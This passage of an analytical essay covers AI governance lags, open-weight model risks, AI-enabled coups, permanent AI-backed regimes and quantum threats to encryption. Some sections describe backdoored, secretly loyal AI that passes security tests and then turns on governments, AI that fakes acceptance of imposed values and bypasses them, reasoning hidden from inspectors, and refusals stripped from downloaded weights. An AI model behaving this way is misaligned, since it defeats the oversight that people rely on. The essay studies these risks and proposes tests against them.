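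None of these lags leaves enough time to pass an ordinary law. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a closed model and reached an open one four months later, an emergency order that took two months to issue could stop the release, but a statute that took three years to pass would be too late. The order would also need to bind the developer, and an American order would do little to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

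### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also try to make an open-weight model less dangerous before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

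| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This could matter for an attack that must exploit several flaws in a row. If each flaw is as hard to exploit as a typical task in the test, the chance of exploiting three drops from 74% to 53%. But the released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and an attacker could use DeepSeek's open model instead. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither completed AISI's hardest network.

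Removing material from training is still better than teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, since people who download the weights can strip out the refusals. But they can also restore the missing knowledge with further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training added afterwards, so the large jump in hacking ability came from building on a model whose weights were already public. Somebody else with enough chips and skill might have done something similar, which is a reason to take seriously the part of Barnett's definition that covers models people could modify.

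### Copying a model through its answers

A company can learn from a rival's model without stealing its weights. In *distillation*, it sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Parekh lists distillation, chip smuggling and renting chips abroad as three ways Chinese AI companies have kept close to American ones.

According to Parekh, OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers report that the American models now leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that if distillation became impossible, China's lag, now three to six months, would grow to about nine months.

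That would give American regulators three to six more months of warning each time a new capability appeared. It wouldn't keep the capability from reaching China. It also wouldn't affect models that Chinese companies have already trained on answers from American models, because removing what the Chinese models learned would require everyone who has a copy to cooperate.

### Objections to Barnett's argument

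The list describes how one kind of regime could fail. A government could also govern AI by making companies liable for damage, requiring them to report incidents, or protecting hospitals and power grids. Barnett accepts that much of the list matters less to governments that rely on liability or reporting and are content with less certainty. Under the formal definition, losing the ability to enforce a compute threshold removes one policy from Π. That loss is a point of no return for governance only if no remaining policy would produce an acceptable outcome.

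Barnett answers that slowing or steering AI takes much the same monitoring as halting it. A state that required certain safety methods in every large training run, for example, would still have to know where those runs were. This is a good answer for rules about how companies train models, but a rule against hospitals letting AI prescribe medicine can work without tracking chips.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restricting access to dangerous AI gains only a few months, which fits the lags reported here. But those lags come from a race in which the leaders keep releasing new products for others to imitate. Under Barnett's regime, the leaders would stop too, so the followers would have no better model to distil. The short lags are therefore stronger evidence against one country restraining itself than against a joint halt.

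Defences also spread. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to specific tasks and use them for safety research. If defenders get the most capable closed models first, they have a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model. But a repair can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for Firefox to produce working attacks before users had received the updates. Defenders therefore need to install repairs quickly, but the review of Project Glasswing suggests that they often don't.

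The most optimistic objection is that the most advanced training is still concentrated. Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Few organisations can build sites this large, and they are hard to hide. If the most dangerous AI always needs the largest data centres, governments will know where to look for it.

But a capability that needs a giant data centre when it first appears won't always need one. Suppose a dangerous model requires all of Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, Horinger could train the same model just over a year later. The concentration of chips helps governments control who gets a capability first and gives them some time before others get it. To keep it from spreading after that, they would also have to slow the research that improves efficiency or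 track much smaller sites.

### What is irreversible and what is only costly

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because no government can find and delete every copy. Knowledge of a more efficient algorithm is almost as hard to remove once many people have it. If one company has trained a dangerous model but not released it, the company may well be able to delete it, but other countries can't be sure that it has.

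Failures involving chips can mostly be reversed, though doing so is expensive. Governments could buy back or seize chips, require new ones to report their location, and search for large data centres. Chips also wear out. If 10% of a hidden stock of 50,000 failed every year, about 17,000 would be left after ten years. But this attrition helps only if research also slows down. If research tripled training efficiency every year, the shrinking stock could still do 2.7 times as much training each year as the year before.

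Refused inspections, weak enforcement and the influence of AI companies are the easiest obstacles to reverse, since a new government or a frightened public could change them within a few years. Barnett notes that American and Soviet leaders accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. He doesn't expect leaders to accept comparable inspections of AI today but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

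Some irreversible changes, such as the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, have therefore already happened without making governance impossible. The important question is whether a released model is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett assumes that existing systems are not, so his regime lets people keep using them. This assumption is harder to defend after the hacking results of autumn 2026, especially for models that could help to build more dangerous ones. If a model that anybody can download is catastrophically dangerous, restricting training will no longer be enough, and governments will have to monitor the small clusters that can run it.

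## Whether an AI-backed political order could last indefinitely

A government that monitored every chip would have great power over AI, but voters or a later government could still change its policy. They might lose that ability for good if a small ruling group had AI systems that obeyed it completely. Unlike MIRI's superintelligence, the AI would do what its owners wanted, and unlike gradual dependence on AI, the result would be deliberate. (Kop fears similar dominance by whoever leads in quantum technology.)

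*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that an AI-backed political order could last. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Finnveden and colleagues define *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that a dominant institution with AGI could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue only that this is possible, and say little about how likely it is.

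### How AI could prevent regime change

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down governments or changed their values, and argue that AGI could remove all of them.

| Cause of change | Past example | Why it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | A world government has no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
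| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | No rival is strong enough to exploit it, or the regime halts research |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | AI soldiers and police stay loyal |

Storing values is the easiest part. If a computer keeps three copies of a file, and each has a 1% chance of an error at a given place, a majority vote among the copies is wrong there about 0.03% of the time. With 11 copies, it is wrong about once in two billion. This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, so the regime would have to keep its copies far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

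A written constitution does not record how its drafters would have judged cases they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing values in a digital mind instead. When an unforeseen case came up, the regime could start a fresh copy of this mind, explain the case and follow its ruling. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

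AI would also do the work that regimes now need people to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. An opposition couldn't win over AI officials and soldiers whose loyalty never changes.

Rebels outside the state would face surveillance. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips whose combined computing power may match a human brain's. At that price, using such a system to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. If computing became 100 times cheaper, it would cost $7 trillion, or roughly 6% of world output. At the historical rates that Finnveden and colleagues cite, that fall in price would take 8 to 26 years. They doubt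 that a regime would need to watch everyone this closely, since it would mainly want to stop people from building very destructive weapons or escaping into space.

### What the argument assumes

For an AI-backed political order to last indefinitely, somebody would first have to solve the alignment problem, at least for AI of roughly human ability. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than aligning a superintelligence in the middle of a race. A regime that already dominated the world could ban competing AI systems and study its own for as long as it liked. But if nobody solves the problem in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge.

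The regime must also start with uncontested military and economic dominance. Nobody is close to that today. *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. MacAskill thinks AI could change this quickly, and his argument is much like Bostrom's about a fast takeoff.

Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that nature has about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing an unrecoverable collapse. An AI civilisation that didn't depend on sunlight or crops would be harder to destroy. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be more powerful than the regime but probably won't appear for billions of years.

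They are fairly confident about storing information and preventing disruption, but less confident about keeping AI systems loyal for very long periods. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but admit they can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

They define lock-in broadly, counting something as locked in once most of the uncertainty about its long-run outcome has gone. A dictator who could change course but never will can therefore also cause lock-in. MacAskill considers such cases central. Under the formal definition used here, that dictator hasn't reached a point of no return, but the citizens have.

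### How a small group could take power

A dictator today needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. If a plot needs the help of 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or informing on the others, there is about a 12% chance that all 20 will cooperate. A plotter with an AI army that obeyed one person wouldn't need the officers' help.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies two further dangers. Developers could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass security tests and then turn on the government. A few officials or company leaders could also keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI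 companies, and established democracies would also be vulnerable.

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Davidson describes three routes to power. Plotters could take over a country's existing armed forces, a private group could build its own, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances, possibly without an obvious coup. Rose Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, says these checks developed to restrain people working at human speed. If a government's AI workforce completes its plans in two months, a court that takes two years to rule can do little about them.

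Forethought has continued this work. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), Stefan Torges argues that unconstrained control of sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a warning shot, though Anthropic's resistance and the courts' split rulings show that several institutions could still object.

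A commenter on a LessWrong summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI, because it could take power for itself once they had replaced the people who might have restrained it. This risk is a good reason for plotters to hesitate, but it is little reassurance to others, since a failed attempt could still end human control.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Under the formal definition, the citizens' last chance to adopt such measures comes before the coup, while enough soldiers and officials can still refuse to take part.

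### The arithmetic of durability

A political order needs a very low yearly risk of collapse to last a thousand years. If that risk is a constant *h*, the chance that the order survives *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
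| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million.

Past political orders were far from permanent. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) puts the life expectancy of a national constitution at 19 years, or about a 5% chance of ending each year. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, or about a 0.45% chance of ending each year. At that rate, an empire has a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90% chance, its yearly risk would have to be more than 40 times lower.

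For a political order to last indefinitely, AI would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse. A regime with a 1% risk of collapse each year has almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years. If AI eliminated foreign invasion, succession crises and military coups but left other causes with a combined risk of 0.2% a year, that chance would rise to only about 14%. The sources of drift that Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out could therefore determine whether the regime lasts, even if they were rare.

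Ending old age might contribute less to a regime's survival than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, evidently because most lose power for other reasons first.

The risk doesn't have to be constant, though. MacAskill describes a *lock-in escape velocity*, at which a regime uses each period in power to secure a longer one. A government that is safe for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the regime has a 70% chance of completing the seven steps needed to last more than 1,000 years, and a 42% chance of completing the 17 needed to last more than a million. If the chance of failure also halves at every step, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting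 forever.

The last chance to prevent permanent rule might therefore come long before the technology for it exists. Arbesman found that old empires were about as likely to fall in any given year as young ones, so they offer no precedent for permanent rule, though none of them could copy its officials.

An order that lasts only decades can still end governance for the people living under it. At the ordinary 1% annual risk of collapse, an order has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, which is longer than most people's working lives. There is therefore much better evidence for a point of no return that is permanent for one generation than for one that is permanent for humanity.

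### Whether stored values would stay the same

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values fixed. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots".

Finnveden and colleagues can answer that companies and nations change partly because new people join them, whereas an AI institution could keep restoring its original members. Their argument has more trouble with software decay, which happens mostly because everything around the software changes. An AI official restored to its state of 500 years earlier would still be loyal but too out of date to do its job, and if the regime let it learn, its values might drift.

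Finnveden and colleagues propose that experienced systems handle daily business, more recently restored ones supervise them, and completely fresh copies decide the most important questions. But the fresh copies need a briefing, and whoever writes it has great influence over their decisions. A copy of Madison that first heard of the internet from the secret police might approve of censoring it. The regime could brief several copies in different ways and let them argue, as Finnveden and colleagues also suggest, which should expose a careless or one-sided summary. This helps less if every available source has drifted in the same direction. Even a million copies of the same mind will share its blind spots, although their hardware errors are mostly independent.

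Some disagreements about meaning have no correct answer. An AI that must "preserve democracy" would have to decide whether digital minds can vote, and whether someone who makes a million copies of himself gets a million votes. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such cases can blur the difference between drift and a sensible response to new facts. A cautious regime could pick a safe compromise, forbid further discussion, and if necessary halt philosophical and technological progress. This might work, but the lock-in argument would then apply only to regimes willing to stagnate.

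How long an order has lasted also depends on how much change the definition allows. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have secured some of their values for an extremely long time, in modified but recognisable form. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, and Americans have amended it 27 times, including to abolish slavery and give women the vote. If the definition requires only elected government, the order has survived, but it has ended more than once if the definition also covers who may take part.

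*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a more basic objection. It predicts that advanced AI systems would only pretend to accept a constitution that developers forced on them, and would try to delete or bypass it as soon as they could. If so, a regime that relied on them would be much less secure than it appeared. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that a regime could use AI of only human ability and inspect its reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute has found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes such inspection look more difficult than it did in 2023.

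Even loyal AI systems could lead a regime into serious mistakes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and an AI that keep learning from each other's stated beliefs. If they trust each other enough, they mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them, for new evidence. In a group of 101, the model predicts that the group will become confident of something false if each side discounts the other's reports by less than a factor of ten. Factors outside the model work against this, but a ruling group that silenced its critics would weaken some of them. The false belief might help preserve the regime, or it might lead to a disaster that an open society would have avoided.

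### Rivals and quarrels among the rulers

A reader of MacAskill's summary on LessWrong argues that some groups will lock themselves in forever but will lose to groups that can still change. The argument is strong if several powers exist, particularly if a regime has halted research to keep its values fixed. A rival that starts with 1% of the world's resources and whose annual growth rate is one percentage point higher would catch up in about 460 years.

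Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the regime already dominates the world and can suppress rivals while they are weak. They add that competition might not favour any particular values, because an AI system could be equally good at business or war whatever its ultimate goals. MacAskill also considers a world with several powers in which defence is much easier than attack. Each power could then keep its territory and institutions indefinitely. But he notes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, didn't last.

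Hanson doubts that anyone will achieve dominance. He thinks MacAskill's only plausible route to it is a sudden leap in which one AI outgrows all others, and he considers that unlikely. His objection only partly applies to the coup scenarios, since a leader who already controls a powerful state needs no such leap to take it over. But a national dictatorship still has foreign rivals, so it doesn't meet Finnveden and colleagues' conditions for lasting millions of years.

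Rulers may also turn against each other. If five generals each command a fifth of an AI army, any three of them can overthrow the other two. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the rulers could build AI systems to enforce a compromise that none of them could break later. MacAskill describes treaties between countries that would work the same way, provided each side could verify whom the other's military AI obeyed. If a single dictator commands the whole army, nobody can split it, but the regime's survival depends on the dictator not changing their mind. A dictator with a 0.1% chance each year of deciding to give up power has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. MacAskill expects that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, and that a fanatic might do so to prevent a later change of mind.

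### What the historical record can show

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people rarely have large effects on the distant future. Economists who look for lasting effects of past events find surprisingly few. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, the places hit hardest didn't differ significantly from other places in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found some exceptions, such as lower social trust in the African regions that suffered most from the slave trade, but other scholars dispute many of these. Thorstad also points out that nobody has a good record of forecasting social matters centuries ahead. He concludes that people who claim a lasting effect have to show why their case is different.

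MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues give more specific reasons by naming the causes of past change and explaining how AI could remove them. This meets Thorstad's demand for a reason, but they don't show that their list of causes is complete. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review on the blog Crooked Timber, disputes MacAskill's historical claim that societies are often easy to shape early on and become rigid later, like cooling glass.

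Even supporters consider the case incomplete. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument for this century's importance, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail. MacAskill isn't confident that the events he describes will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to deserve attention.

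### Lock-in that people might want

Most people want some things to last, such as bans on slavery and torture. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on an OpenAI blog, Ball (2026) quotes Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". An AI that enforced a bill of rights and that no president could dismiss would be a much stronger barrier. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except changes that people endorse, such as those made by democratic vote.

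But to enforce even a good constitution this way, the AI would need enough power to defeat the army of any government that broke the rules. Whoever wrote or secretly altered its instructions would have that power too, and could use it to rule as a tyrant. MacAskill calls a related difficulty the *lock-in paradox*, in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger, because a central authority strong enough to limit competition between values could become the permanent ruler it was meant to prevent.

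The people writing the rules may also be wrong. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warns that locking in today's best guesses could entrench errors that nobody can see yet. Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years, so that one generation could not bind the next. A compromise is to make a few rights very hard to remove and require each generation to renew everything else. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends postponing some irreversible decisions, which also leaves more time to find mistakes.

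### What would settle the matter

Observation alone can't establish that an order will last for a thousand years. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk of collapse is below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 years of observation without a collapse. Even if 200 countries adopted the same system, collecting that many years of observation would take 150 years.

Researchers could test parts of the argument much sooner by giving AI institutions a fixed constitution, running them through thousands of simulated years of new technologies and unfamiliar disputes, and comparing their later rulings with those of the original system. Frequent changes in the rulings would undermine the claim that fresh copies prevent drift, while a lack of change would be weaker evidence because the designers can only simulate problems they have thought of.

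*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes several signs that a model's character has become fixed, including that reversing its core refusals requires large changes to its weights or makes it less capable. If new generations of real models showed this more strongly, AI that remained loyal for a long time would be more plausible, but mistakes in its values would also be harder to correct.

The most urgent tests concern whether a small group could take power at all. One team could plant secret loyalties in some AI models, and a second team could try to find them without knowing which models were affected. Armed forces could check whether one person's orders are enough to make their AI systems act against the government. If the second team reliably found the planted loyalties and no single person could command the military systems, an AI-backed political order would be much harder to start,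 regardless of how long it could last.

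## When encrypted data is lost for good

Some losses are permanent as soon as they happen, whereas nobody can confirm in advance that a political order will last forever. If a foreign intelligence service copies an encrypted message, the sender can't get the copy back or protect it with better encryption. The service may be unable to read the message today, but if it gets a large enough quantum computer while the message still matters, the sender won't be able to stop it from reading the message.

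### How Shor's algorithm breaks public-key encryption

When two computers communicate over a line that others can tap, they first have to agree on a secret key. They do this with public-key cryptography, then both use that key to encrypt the conversation with a faster method such as AES. RSA, the older public-key method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the discrete logarithm problem. A computer adds a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker who sees only the first and last points has to work out that number.

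In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to solve both problems. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the same six again. Half of six is three, and 2³ is 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21.

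An RSA-2048 key contains a 617-digit number, and its pattern is far too long for any computer to step through. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a combination of a vast number of powers at once, then make the parts interfere so that a measurement reveals the pattern's length. The best attack known for ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² operations, according to Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. At a billion billion operations per second, that would take about 165 million years.

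AES has no such pattern. The best quantum attack on its 128-bit version is Grover's algorithm, which needs about 2⁶⁴ steps, one after another. At one step per microsecond, that takes almost 600,000 years. Quantum computers therefore threaten the key agreement rather than the encryption of the conversation, but an attacker who recovers the key can read everything. The mathematics is not in doubt, and *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalises the attacks on RSA-2048 and a standard elliptic curve in a proof checker. Nobody knows when somebody will build a *cryptographically relevant quantum computer*, one large and reliable enough to carry them out.

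### Interception as the point of no return

In an attack called *harvest now, decrypt later*, an adversary records encrypted traffic, including the messages in which two computers agree on a key, and stores it until a machine exists that can decrypt it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already doing this.

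For the sender, interception is the point of no return. Until then, the sender can choose encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Afterwards, the set Π of feasible policies is almost empty, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an adversary holds. Sometimes the sender can make the secret worthless, for example by changing a password, but nobody can change a patient's medical history or the identity of a newspaper's source. The sender seldom knows whether anyone made a copy, so it is safest to assume that someone copied everything sent over an open network.

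Digital signatures are different because a forged one works only if somebody still accepts the old key. A phone, for example, uses a signature to check that an update came from its maker, and Shor's algorithm would let an attacker with a quantum computer forge that signature. But if the maker replaces its key in 2030 and phones stop trusting the old one, a quantum computer built in 2033 won't help the attacker forge an update with the old key. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti makes a similar distinction between data that must stay secret for years and short-lived checks such as signing in to a bank account. Even a thirty-year contract is safe if the parties sign it again with a newer method while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

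This works only if somebody can replace the keys. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are dormant and vulnerable, about a ninth of all that will ever exist. Many of the owners have lost their keys, so they can't move the coins to a safer address. The people who run Bitcoin could still agree to freeze the coins before a thief takes them. Babbush and colleagues also suggest that governments could license the coins' recovery, as they do with sunken treasure. Either would be a difficult political decision, but unlike with an intercepted message, there is still time to act until a capable quantum computer exists.

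### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to three numbers. Data must stay secret for *X* years, replacing the old encryption takes *Y* years, and a capable machine is *Z* years away. The organisation sends its last message with the old encryption in year *Y*, and that message has to stay secret until year *X* + *Y*. If the machine arrives before then, an adversary with a copy can read the message too early. Secrets are therefore exposed when

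*X* + *Y* > *Z*.

Suppose an organisation's secrets must last 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 5, and the machine is 8 years away. The first two add up to 15, which is more than 8. The last vulnerable message, sent in year 5, must stay secret until year 15 but becomes readable in year 8. If secrets need to last only 3 years, the sum is exactly 8, and the last message no longer needs protection when the machine arrives. Nothing is exposed, but a one-year delay in the replacement would expose a year's worth of messages.

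Rearranging the inequality gives two deadlines. The organisation has to stop using the old encryption by year *Z* − *X* and start replacing it by year *Z* − *X* − *Y*. The second deadline is the organisation's point of no return. The table keeps *Y* at 5 and *Z* at 8.

| Secrets must last | Last safe date for the old encryption | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | In 7 years | In 2 years |
| 3 years | In 5 years | Today |
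| 10 years | 2 years ago | 7 years ago |
| 30 years | 22 years ago | 27 years ago |

An organisation that replaced all its encryption overnight would still be too late to protect ten-year secrets sent in the past two years. It should still hurry, because each message has its own point of no return and the organisation loses new ones for as long as it waits. If it converts its systems evenly over five years, it exposes two and a half years' worth of messages, because half of its traffic in that time still uses the old encryption. If it finishes in three years, it exposes only one and a half years' worth.

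### How large the machine has to be

Forecasts of *Z* depend partly on how many qubits Shor's algorithm needs. *Physical* qubits make too many errors to run it directly, so engineers combine many of them into each reliable *logical* qubit. In 2012 researchers thought that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits, according to *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the estimate to 20 million, and *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced it to just under 900,000. Over those 13 years, the estimate halved about every 15 months.

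Several teams published much lower estimates in 2026, mostly for other kinds of hardware. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, use more compact error-correcting codes. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, assume a computer made of single atoms held and moved by lasers. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, assume *cat qubits*, circuits that suppress one of the two main types of error. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) assumes the same hardware as Gidney and improves the program.

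| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 900,000 | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | – |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | About 10 days |
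| Babbush and colleagues, spring 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 23,000 | 3.1 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 30,000 | 1 hour |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1 million | 2.7 days |

The lowest estimates depend on hardware that nobody has built. Gidney's design uses 1,399 logical qubits, with about 640 physical qubits for each. The cat-qubit design uses slightly more logical qubits, 1,433, but only about 16 physical qubits for each, so nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming better qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a qubit flips by accident about once in a hundred years, which is far longer than anyone has measured. If it flipped once an hour, they would need about 45,000 qubits. Pappalardo's team works with Alice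 & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, and many of Cain's team work for Oratomic, an atomic-computing company, so both teams have an interest in showing that their approach is promising.

The estimates also can't keep falling at the old rate for much longer. Each logical qubit takes at least one physical qubit, so a program with 1,400 logical qubits needs at least 1,400 physical ones. The lowest estimates are already within a factor of about ten of that, so *Z* now depends more on builders than on theorists. Cain and colleagues report that atomic machines have computed reliably with up to 500 qubits, and that physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms but not yet computed with them. Getting from 500 to 26,000 takes just under six doublings.

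Quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve encryption before RSA. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit curve takes at most 90 million of the most demanding basic operations, whereas Gidney estimates 6.5 billion for RSA-2048. They also estimate that it takes 1,200 logical qubits, and French researchers independently arrived at 1,193, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). Engineers adopted elliptic curves because their short keys protect against ordinary computers as well as long RSA keys do, but short keys are a disadvantage against a quantum computer.

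Membrey cites this year's Global Risk Institute survey of experts, in which the average odds of a quantum computer able to break older encryption within ten years rose to between 28% and 49%, the highest so far. He works for a VPN company that offers quantum-resistant encryption, but the survey is not his. If someone today copies data sent over the internet under the older encryption, and the data must stay secret for ten years, those are roughly the odds that they will be able to read it within that time.

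### Replacing the old encryption

*Post-quantum cryptography* runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, even with a quantum computer. The American standards body NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Żarski and colleagues find that organisations can already replace key agreement with little difficulty, but that it is harder to replace signatures or to upgrade devices with slow radio links. This is fortunate, because the permanent damage comes from delay in replacing key agreement.

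Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already support ML-KEM, the new standard for key agreement (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says about 70% of British internet traffic now has post-quantum protection (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The remaining 30% may matter more than its size suggests. A few large companies can convert a great deal of traffic with one software update, but an old hospital system that carries little traffic may hold records that have to stay private for a lifetime.

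On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, that names harvesting as a threat. It requires federal agencies to use post-quantum key agreement in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Two days later, the government's budget director set out the steps in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). Agencies are to make inventories first, then run pilots, convert the priority systems, and finish the rest by 2035. Vought states that no quantum computer able to break current encryption is known to exist, but that one may appear in the coming decade.

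It is right to convert key agreement before signatures, but the dates look late by Mosca's inequality. An agency that meets the 2030 deadline could still send a ten-year secret on the last day before it converts, and that secret would have to hold until the end of 2040. If the yearly chance implied by the expert survey stays constant, there is a 37–61% chance that a capable quantum computer will exist by then. The deadline therefore suits a government that cares mainly about secrets lasting a few years, or one that expects the machine to take much longer than the surveyed experts do.

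### Weaknesses found by AI

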